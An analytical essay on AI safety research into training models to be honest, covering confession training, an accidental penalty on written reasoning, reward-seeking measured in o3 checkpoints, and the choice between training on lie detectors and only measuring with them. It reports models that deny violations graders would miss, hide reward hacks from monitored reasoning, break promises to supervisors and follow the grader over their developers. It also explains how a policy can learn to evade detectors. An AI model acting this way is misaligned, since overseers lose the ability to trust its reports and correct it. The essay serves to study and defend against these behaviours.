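The argument for confessions is weakest for violations that are hard to see. Suppose an agent breaks a rule somewhere in thousands of steps, and the grader would detect a false denial only 3% of the time. An explanation of the violation takes some effort to follow, so the grader wrongly rejects 10% of true admissions. The grader then accepts 97% of false denials but only 90% of true admissions, so training favours denial. The agent could also confess to a few trivial faults and omit the serious one, and a grader that has not detected the omission will accept the report as complete.

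The policy can only exploit this if it can predict what the grader will miss. Suppose the grader catches 40% of false denials on average, and the policy can't predict which ones. Denying works 60% of the time and confessing works 90% of the time, so the policy does best by confessing everything. Once it can predict which denials will be caught, it can confess the obvious violations and deny the rest. This is the same change that made Cundy and Gleave's detector ineffective, and more capable models are likely to be better at such predictions.

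A confession could also state what the grader would conclude from the record instead of what happened, which is how Christiano and colleagues' human simulator fails.

OpenAI says that almost all missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception. But rewarding honesty can only bring out what a model has represented about its own behaviour, so confessions offer little protection against harm the model doesn't recognise. An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment after mistaking it for temporary data will honestly report that it followed its instructions. The grader can't correct the report either, because it has no record of the right answer.

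A confession also follows a fixed form. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the free-form reasoning it writes before it answers. In many tests, an AI monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though in some tests the confession helped. Many of these tests checked for the influence of a hint or a bias rather than for wrongdoing, so the results may understate how useful confessions are.

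Training confessions could also change the policy's ordinary answers, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't make the main answers worse or more honest. OpenAI likewise describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

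### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers can use a model's written reasoning to catch it taking shortcuts partly because they usually don't reward or punish what the reasoning contains. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe an accidental exception, in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also penalized the reasoning in which the model discussed them.

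The measurements come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives them, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
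| Share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the model was improving, although its solutions were getting worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

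In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although both runs were small and may have differed in other ways. Cundy and Gleave mention a similar result from an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, who deliberately penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

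### Models that follow the grader

A policy might also learn from its rewards the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

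The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader by changing what it believes about the grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers' wishes, and the second should be if it follows the grader.

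They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could only finish its programming task by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
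|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one.

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. The late version might therefore score better on an ordinary honesty test if it assumes that the test rewards honesty. Confession training is similarly ambiguous, because a model that reports accurately may be honest or may have learned that this grader rewards accurate reports. The difference matters when the grader is absent or can't check the report.

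Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to the invented documents in general. The trend was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others.

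To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had learned to please, but it often failed for the copy trained to please users. It also detected a change in a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. That model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. These checks support the measurement, but the o3 versions had no safety training, so their rates of broken promises don't describe the released product.

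Developers usually correct bad behaviour by training against it. If the model is reward-seeking, this may only teach it that graders penalise the behaviour in one more situation.

### Train on the detector, or only measure with it?

A developer with a good lie detector has to decide whether to use it in training or keep it for checking the finished model.

The case for using the lie detector in training is that measurement alone doesn't make a model honest. A developer who finds that a policy lies in a fifth of its answers still has to change something, and the detector is the most direct source of better labels. Cundy and Gleave show that this can work. Their GRPO policy lied in only 8% of answers when the detector caught 95% of lies. They also expect developers to adopt such methods anyway to spend less on labels, so it is useful to know when the methods are safe.

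The case for keeping the detector out of training is that a developer needs a test the policy has not learned to pass. The policy trained with the 57% detector lied in 93% of its answers, but nearly all of those answers passed the detector. A developer who checked it with the same detector at the same setting would have thought it was honest. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter setting could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms, and the developer would have needed a reason to try it.

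Internal measurements can also reveal what a model's text doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The prompts hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. If Anthropic had penalised such signs, their absence later would have been much harder to interpret. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models for reward-seeking during training, not only after release.

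As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave suggest training with one detector and keeping another for checking. The second should differ from the first as much as possible, because two detectors trained on the same labels are likely to miss the same lies.

Even a detector kept only for checking exerts some selection pressure if the developer discards every model that fails and trains again, though much less than training against the detector would. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, which always passes the check, and half produce a deceptive one, which passes 10% of the time. About 9% of the models that pass are then deceptive. If only one run in 20 produces an honest model, that figure rises to about 66%. Repeated checking is therefore useful when training usually produces honest models, but it isn't enough when training usually produces deceptive ones.

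Confessions fall between the two uses. Training rewards the report, but the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer it describes. If a developer deducted points from the answer for each admitted violation, the model would have less reason to admit anything. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, and each accepted report earns 1 point. Confessing then earns 0.4 points more on average than denying, so a deduction of more than 0.4 points would make denial the better choice.
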